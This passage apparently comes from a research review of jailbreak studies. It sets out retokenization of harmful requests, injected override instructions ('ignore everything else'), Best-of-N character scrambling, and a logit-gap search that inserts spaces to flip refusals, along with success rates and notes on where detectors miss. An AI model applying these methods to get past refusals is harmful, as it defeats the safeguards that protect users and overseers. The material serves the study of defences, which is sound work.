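| GCG with retokenization | 0.113 | 0.167 | 0.236 |
| AutoDAN with retokenization | 0.099 | 0.390 | 0.670 |
| FFA with retokenization | 0.041 | 0.250 | 0.458 |

Retokenization raised the score for every model on every set of requests. On Llama 3, it also beat the three other attacks on every set. The score on Malicious rose from 0.176 to 0.517, while GCG, the best of the other attacks, reached 0.311. The score on Masterkey rose less, from 0.272 to 0.451, because the models already gave some help with those requests when the split was canonical.

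Existing attacks often beat retokenization on the other two models. On Gemma 2, AutoDAN scored almost three times as high as retokenization on AdvBench, and GCG scored 0.385 on Malicious, compared with 0.104 for retokenization. On OLMo 2, FFA scored higher than retokenization on all three sets. Geh and colleagues describe their method as competitive with existing attacks. That is fair across all three models, but it depends heavily on the results for Llama 3, the smallest of them. GCG ran for only 100 steps, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

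An average score of 0.275 could come from a few very useful answers among many refusals, or from many partly useful ones. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the harmfulness of every response from 1 to 5, and they reported the share that received a 5. By this stricter measure, retokenization had a large effect on Llama 3 on AdvBench, raising the share from 1.1 to 23.7 percent. It had a modest effect on the other two models, raising the share from 0.6 to 6.1 percent for Gemma 2 and from 0.3 to 10.8 percent for OLMo 2. On Malicious, Gemma 2 reached only 1.4 percent.

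A high score also doesn't mean that the model understood the request perfectly. In the paper, Llama 3's highest-scoring response to a request about stealing sensitive information brings up "Sentient AI", apparently because the model misread the split word "sensitive".

### Combining retokenization with other attacks

Retokenization doesn't change the wording of a request, so it can be combined with attacks that do. Geh and colleagues reused the splits they had found for the plain requests, placing them inside the text that the other attacks add, without searching for new ones.

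On OLMo 2, AutoDAN and retokenization together scored 0.670 on AdvBench and 0.697 on Malicious, in both cases more than the sum of their separate scores. This is probably because the two methods affect different parts of the input. AutoDAN surrounds the request with text that makes it look more acceptable, while retokenization changes the tokens of the request itself, which the model might otherwise recognize as harmful.

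Gemma 2's results were less consistent. Adding retokenization to FFA more than doubled the AdvBench score. Adding it to AutoDAN lowered the AdvBench score from 0.429 to 0.390 but raised the Malicious score from 0.336 to 0.406. Adding it to GCG made little difference.

On Llama 3, retokenization improved all three of the other attacks, but every combination did worse than retokenization alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Meta's safety training, deliberately or not, included examples of known jailbreaks, so the added text makes Llama 3 more likely to refuse. This fits the scores on Masterkey, where AutoDAN alone scored 0.146 and FFA alone scored 0.211, both lower than the 0.272 for the plain request. The surrounding text might instead disturb a split chosen for the plain request, but OLMo 2's results show that this doesn't always happen.

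### Adding a retokenized instruction to someone else's request

The study also tests prompt injection. An honest user sends a harmless request, such as how to make apple pie, in its canonical split. An attacker between the user and the model can't alter the request but can append an instruction to ignore everything else and print an offensive phrase. The attacker then uses the search to look for the split of that instruction that makes the phrase most probable.

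The researchers combined 11 requests (one is a duplicate, so only ten are different), 8 versions of the instruction and 5 phrases into 440 combinations. For each combination, they generated 64 responses with the canonical instruction and 64 with the retokenized one. A response counted as a success if it contained the phrase and none of the listed words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot".

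Geh and colleagues report that the average success rate rose from 5.8 to 77.0 percent on one model, from 36.6 to 74.6 percent on another and from 24.0 to 47.8 percent on a third. The charts have no model names, but if they follow the order used in the rest of the paper, the figures belong to Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, respectively. Results varied widely between combinations, with standard deviations of 27 to 34 percentage points for the retokenized instructions. The real rates may be higher, because the models often misspelled or censored the offensive words, and the test counted those responses as failures.

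These gains are larger than most of those for harmful requests, but the task is easier because the model only has to repeat a short phrase, and the search directly maximized the probability of that phrase. The attacker must also be able to insert token IDs into the input. Planting an instruction in a web page or an email is not enough, because the attacker then controls only the text.

### Who can use the attack

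As the poster shows, software for running open models usually turns text into token numbers in one step and passes them to the model in another, so a user only has to replace the numbers in between. Someone who has the weights can also weaken refusals by training the model further, but retokenization is simpler in that it leaves the model unchanged.

Hosted models are much harder to attack this way. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing attacks, notes that their interfaces typically accept only text. This limit also affects attacks like GCG, which build their strings out of tokens. Some of these token sequences change when they are converted to text and tokenized again, so testing software often discards them. An attacker can copy a GCG string that survives this round trip from an open model into a chat window, but a retokenized request loses its chosen split when it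 is sent as text.

A service that accepts token numbers would still be exposed unless it re-encodes the input first. Geh and colleagues point out that some users need this access, for example to fine-tune a model or compute embeddings (numerical representations of text). Removing it would therefore disadvantage those users.

The search also needs the model's probability for the chosen reply, which many proprietary services restrict. An attacker who can submit token numbers can instead try random splits, which require only a way to read the responses, or reuse a split found on another model with the same tokenizer. Such reuse worked in one test, where guard models missed more harmful requests when they received splits chosen for a chat model.

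### Newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of the refusal results on models from 2025 or 2026. Li and colleagues studied refusals in 2026, but they changed the characters of the request instead of retokenizing it. Larger and more recent models could be more or less vulnerable. They tend to understand unusual splits better, which would make their answers more useful to an attacker, but developers may have trained them to refuse more reliably.

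The closest recent evidence comes from *The Tokens Remember*, a paper on facts that developers have tried to change or remove in a finished model. Model editing replaces a stored fact, such as the holder of an office, by adjusting a small part of the model. Unlearning tries to remove a fact, such as a private phone number. Developers usually test the changed model with canonical tokens only. Across five models, six datasets and six editing and unlearning techniques, 38.6 percent of the alternative splits brought back the original answer.

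The researchers looked for splits whose internal states were moderately similar to those of the canonical split. If a split is too similar, the edit affects it as well, and if it is too different, the model may no longer recall the fact. Llama 3's score rises and then falls with distance, which suggests a similar balance for refusals.

The 38.6 percent figure isn't an estimate for refusals, though. *The Tokens Remember* mainly tests techniques that adjust a small, targeted part of the model, not fine-tuning. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning suppressed the original answers more effectively across different splits, but it disturbed related knowledge about five times as much. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, so refusals may carry over to unusual splits better than edited facts do.

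## Inserting characters that split words in requests to chat models

Retokenization fails against a service that accepts only text, but anyone can type a space inside a word, such as "gar den" for "garden". The space leaves every letter in place and, with a BPE tokenizer, always changes the token sequence, but it doesn't always split a token. Llama 3 tokenizes "penguin" as [p, enguin], so a space after "p" falls between two tokens, while a space after "peng" splits "enguin". The effect on refusals depends heavily on where the spaces go.

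### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Random spelling changes were known to get past refusals before anyone tested whether token boundaries were the cause. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed a harmful request and sent each version to the model until one produced a harmful answer or they reached N attempts. The text version of the attack scrambles the order of characters, switches letters between upper and lower case, and replaces some characters with others. "Where can I plant tulips" might become "wHrEe cAn I plnat tuliqs". All three changes tend to break words into unfamiliar tokens, though none is designed to insert spaces.

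The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing models. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers then checked by hand every answer it flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests to GPT-4o, 78 percent to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 50 percent to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once with the original spelling worked on 0.6 percent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

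Many requests needed far fewer attempts. A hundred attempts per request were enough for 41 percent of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 percent on GPT-4o, where the attempts cost about $9.

Chat models generate text partly at random, so sending the same request many times can also succeed. Hughes and colleagues compared this with changing the spelling, over 500 attempts. Spelling changes worked on 24 to 68 percent of requests, depending on the model, or 3.5 to 22 times the rate for resending the original. The attack also worked at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness in the model's word choice, though its success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points on one model and by 27.7 on the worst-affected one.

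The successful versions produced harmful answers only about 30 percent of the time when the researchers sent them again at the normal temperature. The researchers found no significant link between the content of a request and the changes that worked on it. They concluded that the attack works by adding variety to the input, not through any particular change. This leaves open why a misspelled request sometimes gets an answer when the original does not.

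### Predicting success from the number of attempts

Hughes and colleagues described the growth in success with a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. The left side approaches zero as success approaches 100 percent, and each tenfold increase in $N$ divides it by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through 41 percent at 100 attempts and 78 percent at 10,000 gives about 62 percent at 1,000 and 88 percent at 100,000. Curves the researchers fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack worked best.

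Biroli (2026, *Escaping Alignment*) argues that the growth is not a true power law. In Biroli's mathematical model, some requests are harder to get past a refusal than others, and the exponent slowly rises with the number of attempts. Failures then become rare faster than a fixed exponent predicts, which would explain the low forecasts. Most of the supporting experiments add random noise to the numbers that represent each token inside open language models of three to nine billion parameters. Biroli reports that the structure of the mathematical model also holds for character changes. If so, a developer who uses a power law to extrapolate from a short test will underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

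### Tests on newer closed models

The closed models that Hughes and colleagues attacked date from 2024, and more recent tests cover related attacks rather than the same one. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with six fixed ways of disguising a request, including ciphers, splitting the request into parts, and base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Franco applied each disguise to 7,826 harmful requests, for 46,956 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from other companies classified the answer as harmful.

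The disguises succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 (0.17 percent) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04 percent). When another language model kept rewriting the request in ordinary language, guided by the target's responses, the attack succeeded on 8.5 percent of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent of requests to Fable 5. Franco concludes that disguising the text is no longer a viable attack on leading models by itself.

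The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Franco tried each disguise once per request, whereas Best-of-N relies on hundreds or thousands of different attempts. The six disguises also did not include scattered spaces or random misspellings, which leave a request much easier to read than a cipher does.

Experienced attackers also still disguise text. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from skilled testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 use ciphers. Some of the jailbreaks combine several techniques, so a disguise that fails alone may still help as part of a larger attack.

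Developers sometimes report results for repeated attacks too. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document published with the model, gives success rates for campaigns of 200 attempts. Those campaigns used reinforcement learning, so their success rates don't indicate how well random character changes would work. No one seems to have published a repeat of the 10,000-attempt test on a closed model from 2026.

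### The logit gap

Li and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks propose that misspelled requests get past refusals because the misspellings break up the tokens that a model learned to refuse. To test this, they inserted spaces into requests to open models and measured how close each model was to refusing.

Before a language model produces a token, it gives every entry in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A higher logit makes the token more probable. The logit gap compares two groups of possible first tokens in the answer:

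$$\text{Gap} = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \text{logit}(r) - \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{logit}(a)$$

The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "I". The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains "Sure", "Okay", "Here" and "Step", which often begin a cooperative answer. A positive gap means the highest-scoring refusal token has a higher logit than the highest-scoring cooperative token. Since a token's probability grows exponentially with its logit, a gap of 5 makes the refusal token about 148 ($e^5$) times as probable as the cooperative one.

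The gap is quick to compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer, but it only covers the first token. An answer that starts with "Here" can still be a refusal, and one that starts with "I" can continue as "I can help with that" or "I can't".

Li and colleagues compared the gap with four models' full answers to 100 HarmBench requests. The models refused none of the requests with a negative gap and 94 percent of those with a gap above 20. Across all four models, a randomly chosen refused request had a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure was 98 percent for Llama-3.1-8B but 66 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B, so the gap predicts refusals much better for some models than for others.

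### Searching for spaces that flip the gap

The search tries a space at each possible position in the request and keeps the one that lowers the gap most. It then repeats this on the altered request until the gap is negative or it has added 20 spaces. Two checks reject spaces that would distort the text too much for the model. In one example with Qwen-3-4B, eight spaces lowered the gap from 23 to −5. The search needs the model's logits, so someone who can only read a chat model's answers can't run it, but anyone could type the finished request into a chat window.

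Li and colleagues ran the search on 50 HarmBench requests with five models, which they count as five families although two of them are generations of Alibaba's Qwen. They treated a request as refused if its gap was positive before the change. For four of the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged the answers to the requests whose gap had flipped. These are the counts:

| Model | Positive gap before | Gap flipped | Fully harmful | Partly harmful | Not harmful |
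|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 41 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 49 | 42 | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49 | 41 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 39 | 10 | 12 | 17 |

The search flipped the gap on 80 to 100 percent of the refused requests, depending on the model, with Llama lowest and Gemma highest. Li and colleagues note that they designed the search to lower the gap, so these rates mainly show that it works as intended. On Qwen-3-4B, the search flipped the gap for 86 percent of the requests, while adding spaces at random, with 20 tries per request, flipped it for 29 percent. They attribute the difference to random spaces that fall where the tokenizer already splits the word.

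### How often a flipped gap led to harm

The judge rated 30 of the 167 answers fully harmful, 50 partly harmful and 87 not harmful. "Partly harmful" means that the answer addressed the request with significant caveats. The paper reports that 48 percent of the flips led to genuinely harmful content, but this figure includes the partly harmful answers. The fully harmful answers alone make up 18 percent.

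These percentages leave out requests on which the search failed. The four models had a positive gap on 189 requests in total, and the search led to an at least partly harmful answer on 42 percent of them and a fully harmful answer on 16 percent.

The gap predicted behaviour less well after the search than before it. With unaltered requests, the model never refused when the gap was negative. After the search pushed the gap below zero, more than half of the answers were judged "not harmful". Some of these may not be refusals, since the judge also gave that label to general information and to answers to a different question. A model that misreads a split word can give a cooperative answer that doesn't help an attacker.

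The judged counts cover only altered requests, so they can't show how many of Mistral's 30 harmful answers the added spaces caused. Mistral's gap was positive for all 50 unaltered requests, but in the earlier check it answered 48 of 100 requests without any added spaces. This uncertainty matters less for Llama, which answered only 12 of those 100.

The judge also saw only the first 300 characters of each answer. When Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's successor to Fable 5, about a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that reads only the opening would miss such cases. It could also wrongly count an answer as a jailbreak if the answer starts helpfully and then says little. No human checked the judge's ratings of the 167 answers.

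### Whether the split itself is responsible

An inserted space makes a request look odd and also changes its tokens, so the flipped gaps alone don't prove that the split is the cause. In the largest of several checks, Li and colleagues replaced single letters in HarmBench requests to four models. They tried about 26 letters at every position, producing about 520,000 altered requests. Every replacement changed the token sequence, but only 13 to 25 percent, depending on the model, moved the gap by more than one point.

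The replacements that noticeably changed the gap were mostly in words that carry the harmful meaning. Gemini had labelled these words without seeing the gaps. In "how do I evade taxes", for example, "evade" would be such a word and "how" would not. In neutral words, the gap hardly changed at three-quarters or more of the positions. Whether an unusual token weakens a refusal therefore depends partly on its location.

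The paper describes the sensitive positions as a small fraction of the text, although at 35 to 63 percent of positions, at least one replacement letter moved the gap by more than one point. Every replacement changed both the spelling and the token split, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Li and colleagues came closer to separating them by testing eight kinds of Unicode change that add tokens next to a harmful word without breaking it up. These changes moved the gap by 0.48 on average, while ordinary spaces moved it by 1.07. If only oddness mattered, the two might have similar effects.

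This result is useful but limited, because it comes from Qwen-3-4B alone and the averages count shifts in either direction, including those that made a refusal more likely. Both averages are also small compared with the typical gap, which averaged between 9 and 16 on the three instruction-tuned models for which the paper gives a mean. The search achieves its large effects by choosing the best positions and combining the effects of many spaces.

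### Changing one word at a time

The remaining check measures the models' answers instead of the gap. Li and colleagues ran a Best-of-N attack on 200 HarmBench requests but changed only one word in each attempt, either a safety-related word or a neutral one. They included a much larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B. An attempt succeeded if the answer contained none of the phrases typical of a refusal. After up to 200 attempts per request, the success rates were:

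| Model | Safety-related word | Neutral word | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 13.3% | 27.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.0% | 25.0% | 22.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 30.4% | 12.1% | 18.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 34.1% | 16.1% | 18.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.1% | 65.5% | 17.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3% | 58.1% | 16.2 |

Changing a safety-related word worked better than changing a neutral one on all six models, by 16 to 28 points. Changing a neutral word still worked surprisingly often, most often on Gemma and Mistral, so breaking up the harmful words can't be the whole explanation, at least for those two models.

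When Gemini judged whether the answers were harmful, splitting safety-related words worked better than splitting neutral words on only four of the six models. The rates were about equal on Mistral, and neutral words did slightly better on Qwen-2.5-72B. Confusion may explain part of the difference between Gemini's judgments and the results of searching for refusal phrases. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen-3-4B replied to a garbled request by saying that a phrase was unclear. A search for refusal phrases can count that reply as a success even though the attacker learned nothing, and garbling the most important word makes such replies more likely.

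Together, the checks make it likely that breaking up safety-related words contributes to these attacks, but none of them changes the split without also changing the text. Geh and colleagues changed only the split, by retokenizing requests, and still got more help from the models. Li and colleagues also looked in the models' layers and in public safety-training data for reasons why refusals depend so much on particular tokens.

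### Random changes without the search

An attacker who can't read a model's logits has to rely on random changes, and these caused much less harm on Qwen-3-4B. Li and colleagues tested seven types of change on 200 requests to this model. Inserting random spaces led to a harmful answer to one request (0.5 percent). The most effective types, deleting characters and combining several changes, reached 3.0 percent. With so few successes, the differences between types could easily be due to chance.

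Scrambling the letters flipped the gap on 88 percent of requests to the same model but led to a harmful answer on only 0.5 percent. The tests were not identical, but the difference is another reason not to count a flipped gap as a successful attack.

Other models were easier to attack. With up to 200 random versions of each request, drawn from a mixture of changes, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least partly harmful answers to 37 percent of requests and Mistral-7B to 35 percent. Gemma-3-4B did so for 14 percent, and the two Qwen models for about 8 percent. Hughes and colleagues reached 94 percent on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but they allowed 50 times as many attempts.

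It is hard to say from this work whether larger models resist better, because Qwen-2.5-72B is the only model in the study with more than eight billion parameters. In the test with safety-related words, it failed to refuse 30.4 percent of requests, compared with 47.0 percent for the seven-billion-parameter version, but the paper describes a single large model as too little evidence for claims about size.

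## Why refusal weakens while understanding survives

The main explanation for these attacks is that models learn meaning and refusal from very different amounts and kinds of text. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Pretraining covers so much text, some of it messy, that a model learns to understand words in unfamiliar tokens too.
2. Refusals come mostly from safety training, not from pretraining.
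3. Safety training uses much less text, nearly all of it with ordinary spelling and canonical splits.
4. Refusal therefore depends on familiar tokens more than understanding does, so an unusual split can weaken a refusal and leave most of the meaning intact.

Geh and colleagues make a version of this argument for retokenized requests. They argue that safety training makes harmful answers less likely mainly when a request has its canonical tokenization. Pretraining uses enough data for a text's meaning to carry over to many other tokenizations, but safety training may use too little for refusals to do the same. They suggest that a full solution might require including safety in pretraining. They did not test this explanation directly.

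Li and colleagues apply the argument to inserted characters and put more emphasis on the kind of text in the training data. They argue that pretraining data includes typos and stray spaces, while safety data contains only clean text.

The two versions need different evidence. Non-canonical sequences are missing from both pretraining and safety data, so a lack of examples can't explain why retokenization affects refusal more than understanding. Geh and colleagues therefore have to rely on the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. The tokens of a word with a stray space, however, are canonical for the altered text and may well occur in pretraining data.

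### Whether models recover broken words

Benchmark results for retokenized questions support the claim that understanding mostly survives. Li and colleagues tested this claim on 20 words that matter for safety. They broke up each word and asked each model to complete a sentence saying what the word refers to. Qwen-2.5-7B recovered 60 percent of the words, Llama-3.1-8B 45 percent, Mistral-7B 40 percent, Qwen-3-4B 35 percent and Gemma-3-4B 30 percent.

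They describe this as substantial comprehension, but every model except Qwen-2.5-7B failed on more than half of the words. The test has no comparison with unbroken words, so some failures may come from the task itself. A full request gives more context than a single word, so these figures could understate what models understand in an attack.

The argument also depends on refusals failing on requests the model has understood. Li and colleagues don't report whether the words a model recovered were the ones whose fragmentation weakened its refusals.

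### Base models compared with chat models

To find out where refusals come from, Li and colleagues measured the logit gap on 50 unaltered harmful requests, using base models and the chat models built from them. They gave the requests to the base models both as plain text and in the chat format. The average gaps were:

| Model | Base model, plain text | Base model, chat format | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
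| Qwen-2.5-7B | +1.6 | −0.3 | +13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.8 | +1.8 | +15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.6 | +2.6 | +9.0 |

The gap was 3.5 to 9 times as large in the chat models as in the base models given plain text, so training after pretraining creates most of it. The comparison can't separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of chat training, which also changes how a model begins its answers. The small positive gaps in the base models may not reflect a tendency to refuse, since the refusing tokens include common words such as "I", "As" and "No".

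Li and colleagues use this result to reject the rival explanation that rare tokens weaken refusals because pretraining gave the model poor representations of them. The result shows when the refusal signal appears, but it doesn't rule out that explanation, because the base models received only unaltered requests. Safety training could create a strong signal that still depends on representations from pretraining, and those could be worse for rare tokens.

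### What public safety data contains

Li and colleagues also scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, for deliberately fragmented text. They used three detectors:

- One looked for digits inside words, as in "g4rden".
- One looked for repeated switches between upper and lower case within a word, as in "gArDen".
- One looked for at least four consecutive pieces of one to three letters, at least half of them not common short words.

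The first scan, of 30,000 examples, found no deliberately fragmented prompts. In a second scan, of 500 prompts, the detectors flagged one because of an acronym. At that rate they would flag about 60 of the 30,000 examples, so the first result presumably means that none of the flagged prompts looked deliberate.

To check how much the detectors miss, the researchers ran them on 270 prompts that they had altered themselves. The detectors caught all the prompts with digits and 99 percent of those with mixed case. For added spaces, the share depended on the number of spaces:

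| Spaces added | Prompts detected |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 10 | 100% |

Li and colleagues consider this good enough because they say attacks that reliably flip the gap use at least 10 spaces, but their own example flipped it on Qwen-3-4B with eight. The detector also depends on where the spaces fall, because it looks for runs of very short pieces. It would miss "gar dening", and a search that places spaces carefully can leave longer pieces like these.

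The scan is good evidence that heavily disguised requests are rare or absent in these datasets. The text may still contain ordinary misspellings, because people probably make them when writing prompts and none of the detectors checks for them.

Li and colleagues couldn't inspect the tested models' private training data, so they used public datasets as stand-ins, which can't establish what the models learned from. A company that trains its model to resist known jailbreaks, as Meta may have done with Llama 3, might include misspelled requests. A more direct test is to add fragmented requests to the training data. Li and colleagues did this, and in most of the cases where the attack became less effective, the models also refused more harmless requests.

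### Adding up the contribution of each layer

The next step was to look for the refusal signal inside the models. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state, so the final state is the starting state plus all the updates. The model computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary by comparing the final state with that token's vector, or list of numbers.

Li and colleagues took the vector for the highest-scoring refusing token and subtracted the one for the highest-scoring cooperative token. They then measured how far each layer's update $u_\ell$ points along the difference $d$:

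$$c_\ell = d \cdot u_\ell$$

A positive $c_\ell$ pushes the model towards refusing and a negative one towards cooperating. For example, if a model's four layers contributed −2, −1, −1 and 9, its gap would be 5. In the real models, the contributions accounted for 65 to 87 percent of the gap. The researchers attribute the rest to interactions between layers, which a simple sum doesn't include.

Most layers of Qwen-3-4B pushed towards cooperation, and four late layers pushed towards refusal. Layer 35 alone contributed +53, more than enough to outweigh all the negative layers combined. Across the five models, Li and colleagues place the signal in roughly the last 30 percent of layers. An appendix gives wider ranges for Llama and Mistral, covering nearly all of the second half of each model.

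The method favours late layers because $d$ is the difference between two output words, and a model selects its next word late. The same calculation might point to late layers for many choices unrelated to safety, so the result is less informative about where a model detects that a request is harmful.

### Replacing the hidden state with a clean one

Activation patching tests cause and effect by copying part of one run of a model into another. Li and colleagues describe these steps:

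1. Run the unaltered request and save the hidden state after each layer, at the position where the answer will begin.
2. Run the fragmented request and record its gap.
3. Run the fragmented request again, but replace the hidden state after one layer with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, measure the new gap, and repeat for every layer.

The share of the gap that the replacement restores is

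$$\text{restore}(\ell) = \frac{\text{Gap}_{\text{patched}} - \text{Gap}_{\text{fragmented}}}{\text{Gap}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Gap}_{\text{fragmented}}}$$

Suppose the gap is 23 for the clean request and −5 for the fragmented one, a difference of 28 points. If patching after layer 19 raises the fragmented request's gap to 9, it restores 14 of those points, or 50 percent. If patching after layer 18 restored 20 percent, the other 30 percentage points are attributed to layer 19.

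The table compares the layers that favoured refusal in the first method with the layer that had the largest effect when patched. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals from 20 prompts per model.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers favouring refusal | Most credit from patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 36 | 28–35 | Layer 19 (38% ± 21) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 22–26 | Layer 19 (30% ± 20) |
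| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 24–30 | Layer 34 (over 100%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 20–31 | Layer 14 (23% ± 18) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 22–31 | Layer 9 (20% ± 18) |

The paper says that both methods locate the disruption in late layers, but its patching results mostly point to other layers. In all five models, the layer with the most credit falls outside the range that the first method found. For Qwen-3-4B, Llama and Mistral, it is clearly earlier than the last 30 percent of layers.

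The patching results also don't fit the description well. Replacing the state after the final layer should restore the whole gap, because the model then has the clean state when it picks its first word. Replacing it after the first layer should do little, because that position has received hardly any information about the request. Restoration should therefore rise with depth, but in a later run with up to ten prompts per model, it fell. For Llama, it averaged 103 percent in layers 9 to 12, 17 percent in layers 17 to 20 and 4 percent in layers 25 to 28.

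Those numbers would make sense if the researchers had instead copied the fragmented state into the clean run. Either way, most of the change on Llama happens around the middle of the model. One plausible reading is that the middle layers bring information about the request to the position where the answer begins, and the late layers turn it into a first word.

### Differences between model families

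The patching results don't divide the models as clearly as Li and colleagues claim. They say that Qwen and Gemma recover much of the gap from a single layer, while the damage in Llama and Mistral is spread across many layers. But Llama's best layer restored 23 percent and Qwen-2.5-7B's restored 30 percent, each give or take about 20 points. They also say that no layer of Llama or Mistral restored more than 11 percent, which contradicts their own table.

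The researchers note that the groups match the models' tokenizers. They list Llama-3.1 and Mistral as using the tokenization package SentencePiece and the Qwen models as using another package, tiktoken, and they treat Gemma's tokenizer separately. They caution that five models are too few to distinguish the effect of a tokenizer from that of a training method.

The label for Llama-3.1 is also doubtful. Developers generally describe the Llama 3 tokenizer as based on tiktoken, unlike Llama 2's. If that is right, Llama-3.1 belongs in the same group as Qwen and the match no longer holds. The package name is also a poor guide to how a tokenizer splits words, since both packages can run BPE.

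### Safety training and the first words of an answer

An attack may need to change only the first few tokens of a model's answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly affects those tokens. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1 percent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

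The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a text usually continues after such an opening, so safety training could make a model look safe just by making the opening likely.

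The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ shows why this works:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the harmful answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero even when the second factor is close to one. The model is then very unlikely to give the harmful answer on its own, but if something else supplies the first token, the model will probably produce the rest.

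Qi and colleagues tested whether real models had learned this shortcut by comparing the chat models' predictions with the base models' at each token of a harmful answer. The predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response 42.1 percent of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0 percent of the time.

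The usual training methods probably encourage the shortcut of refusing only at the start of an answer. People who write example answers have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always starts with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at stopping partway through.

Li and colleagues see fragmentation as the matching weakness on the input side, because it changes the request's tokens so that the refusal never starts. But flipping the gap often didn't lead to a harmful answer, so the first token doesn't always determine whether the answer is harmful.

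Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent. For GCG on AdvBench, it fell from 65.6 to 19.0 percent. They didn't test fragmented requests, but the training might help there too. A model usually writes canonical tokens even after a fragmented request, so the harmful words would appear whole in its answer and could trigger a late refusal.

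The models in these experiments are old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens, but it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim.

### Refusal as a direction

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the hidden states themselves. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction $r$ in the space of hidden states. They could then remove it from a hidden state $x$:

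$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. For example, if each state had only two numbers, removing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) would leave (0, 4).

Removing the direction at every layer and position made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

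The researchers also tested one GCG-style suffix on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. The suffix greatly reduced the model's activation along the refusal direction, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

Fragmentation doesn't seem to work by drawing attention away in this way. Li and colleagues measured how much attention late layers paid to safety-related words before and after fragmentation. Attention fell by 11 to 29 percent in the Qwen and Gemma models and rose by 9 percent in Llama and 18 percent in Mistral, but the gap collapsed in all five models. A model can apparently attend to a broken word as much as before and still get a weaker refusal signal from it.

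Li and colleagues say they trace the disruption of the refusal direction back to the input. However, their calculations use the difference between two output words, which isn't the direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search because a direction there might only block words such as "I" at the start of an answer. No one has yet measured whether fragmentation reduces the refusal direction they found.

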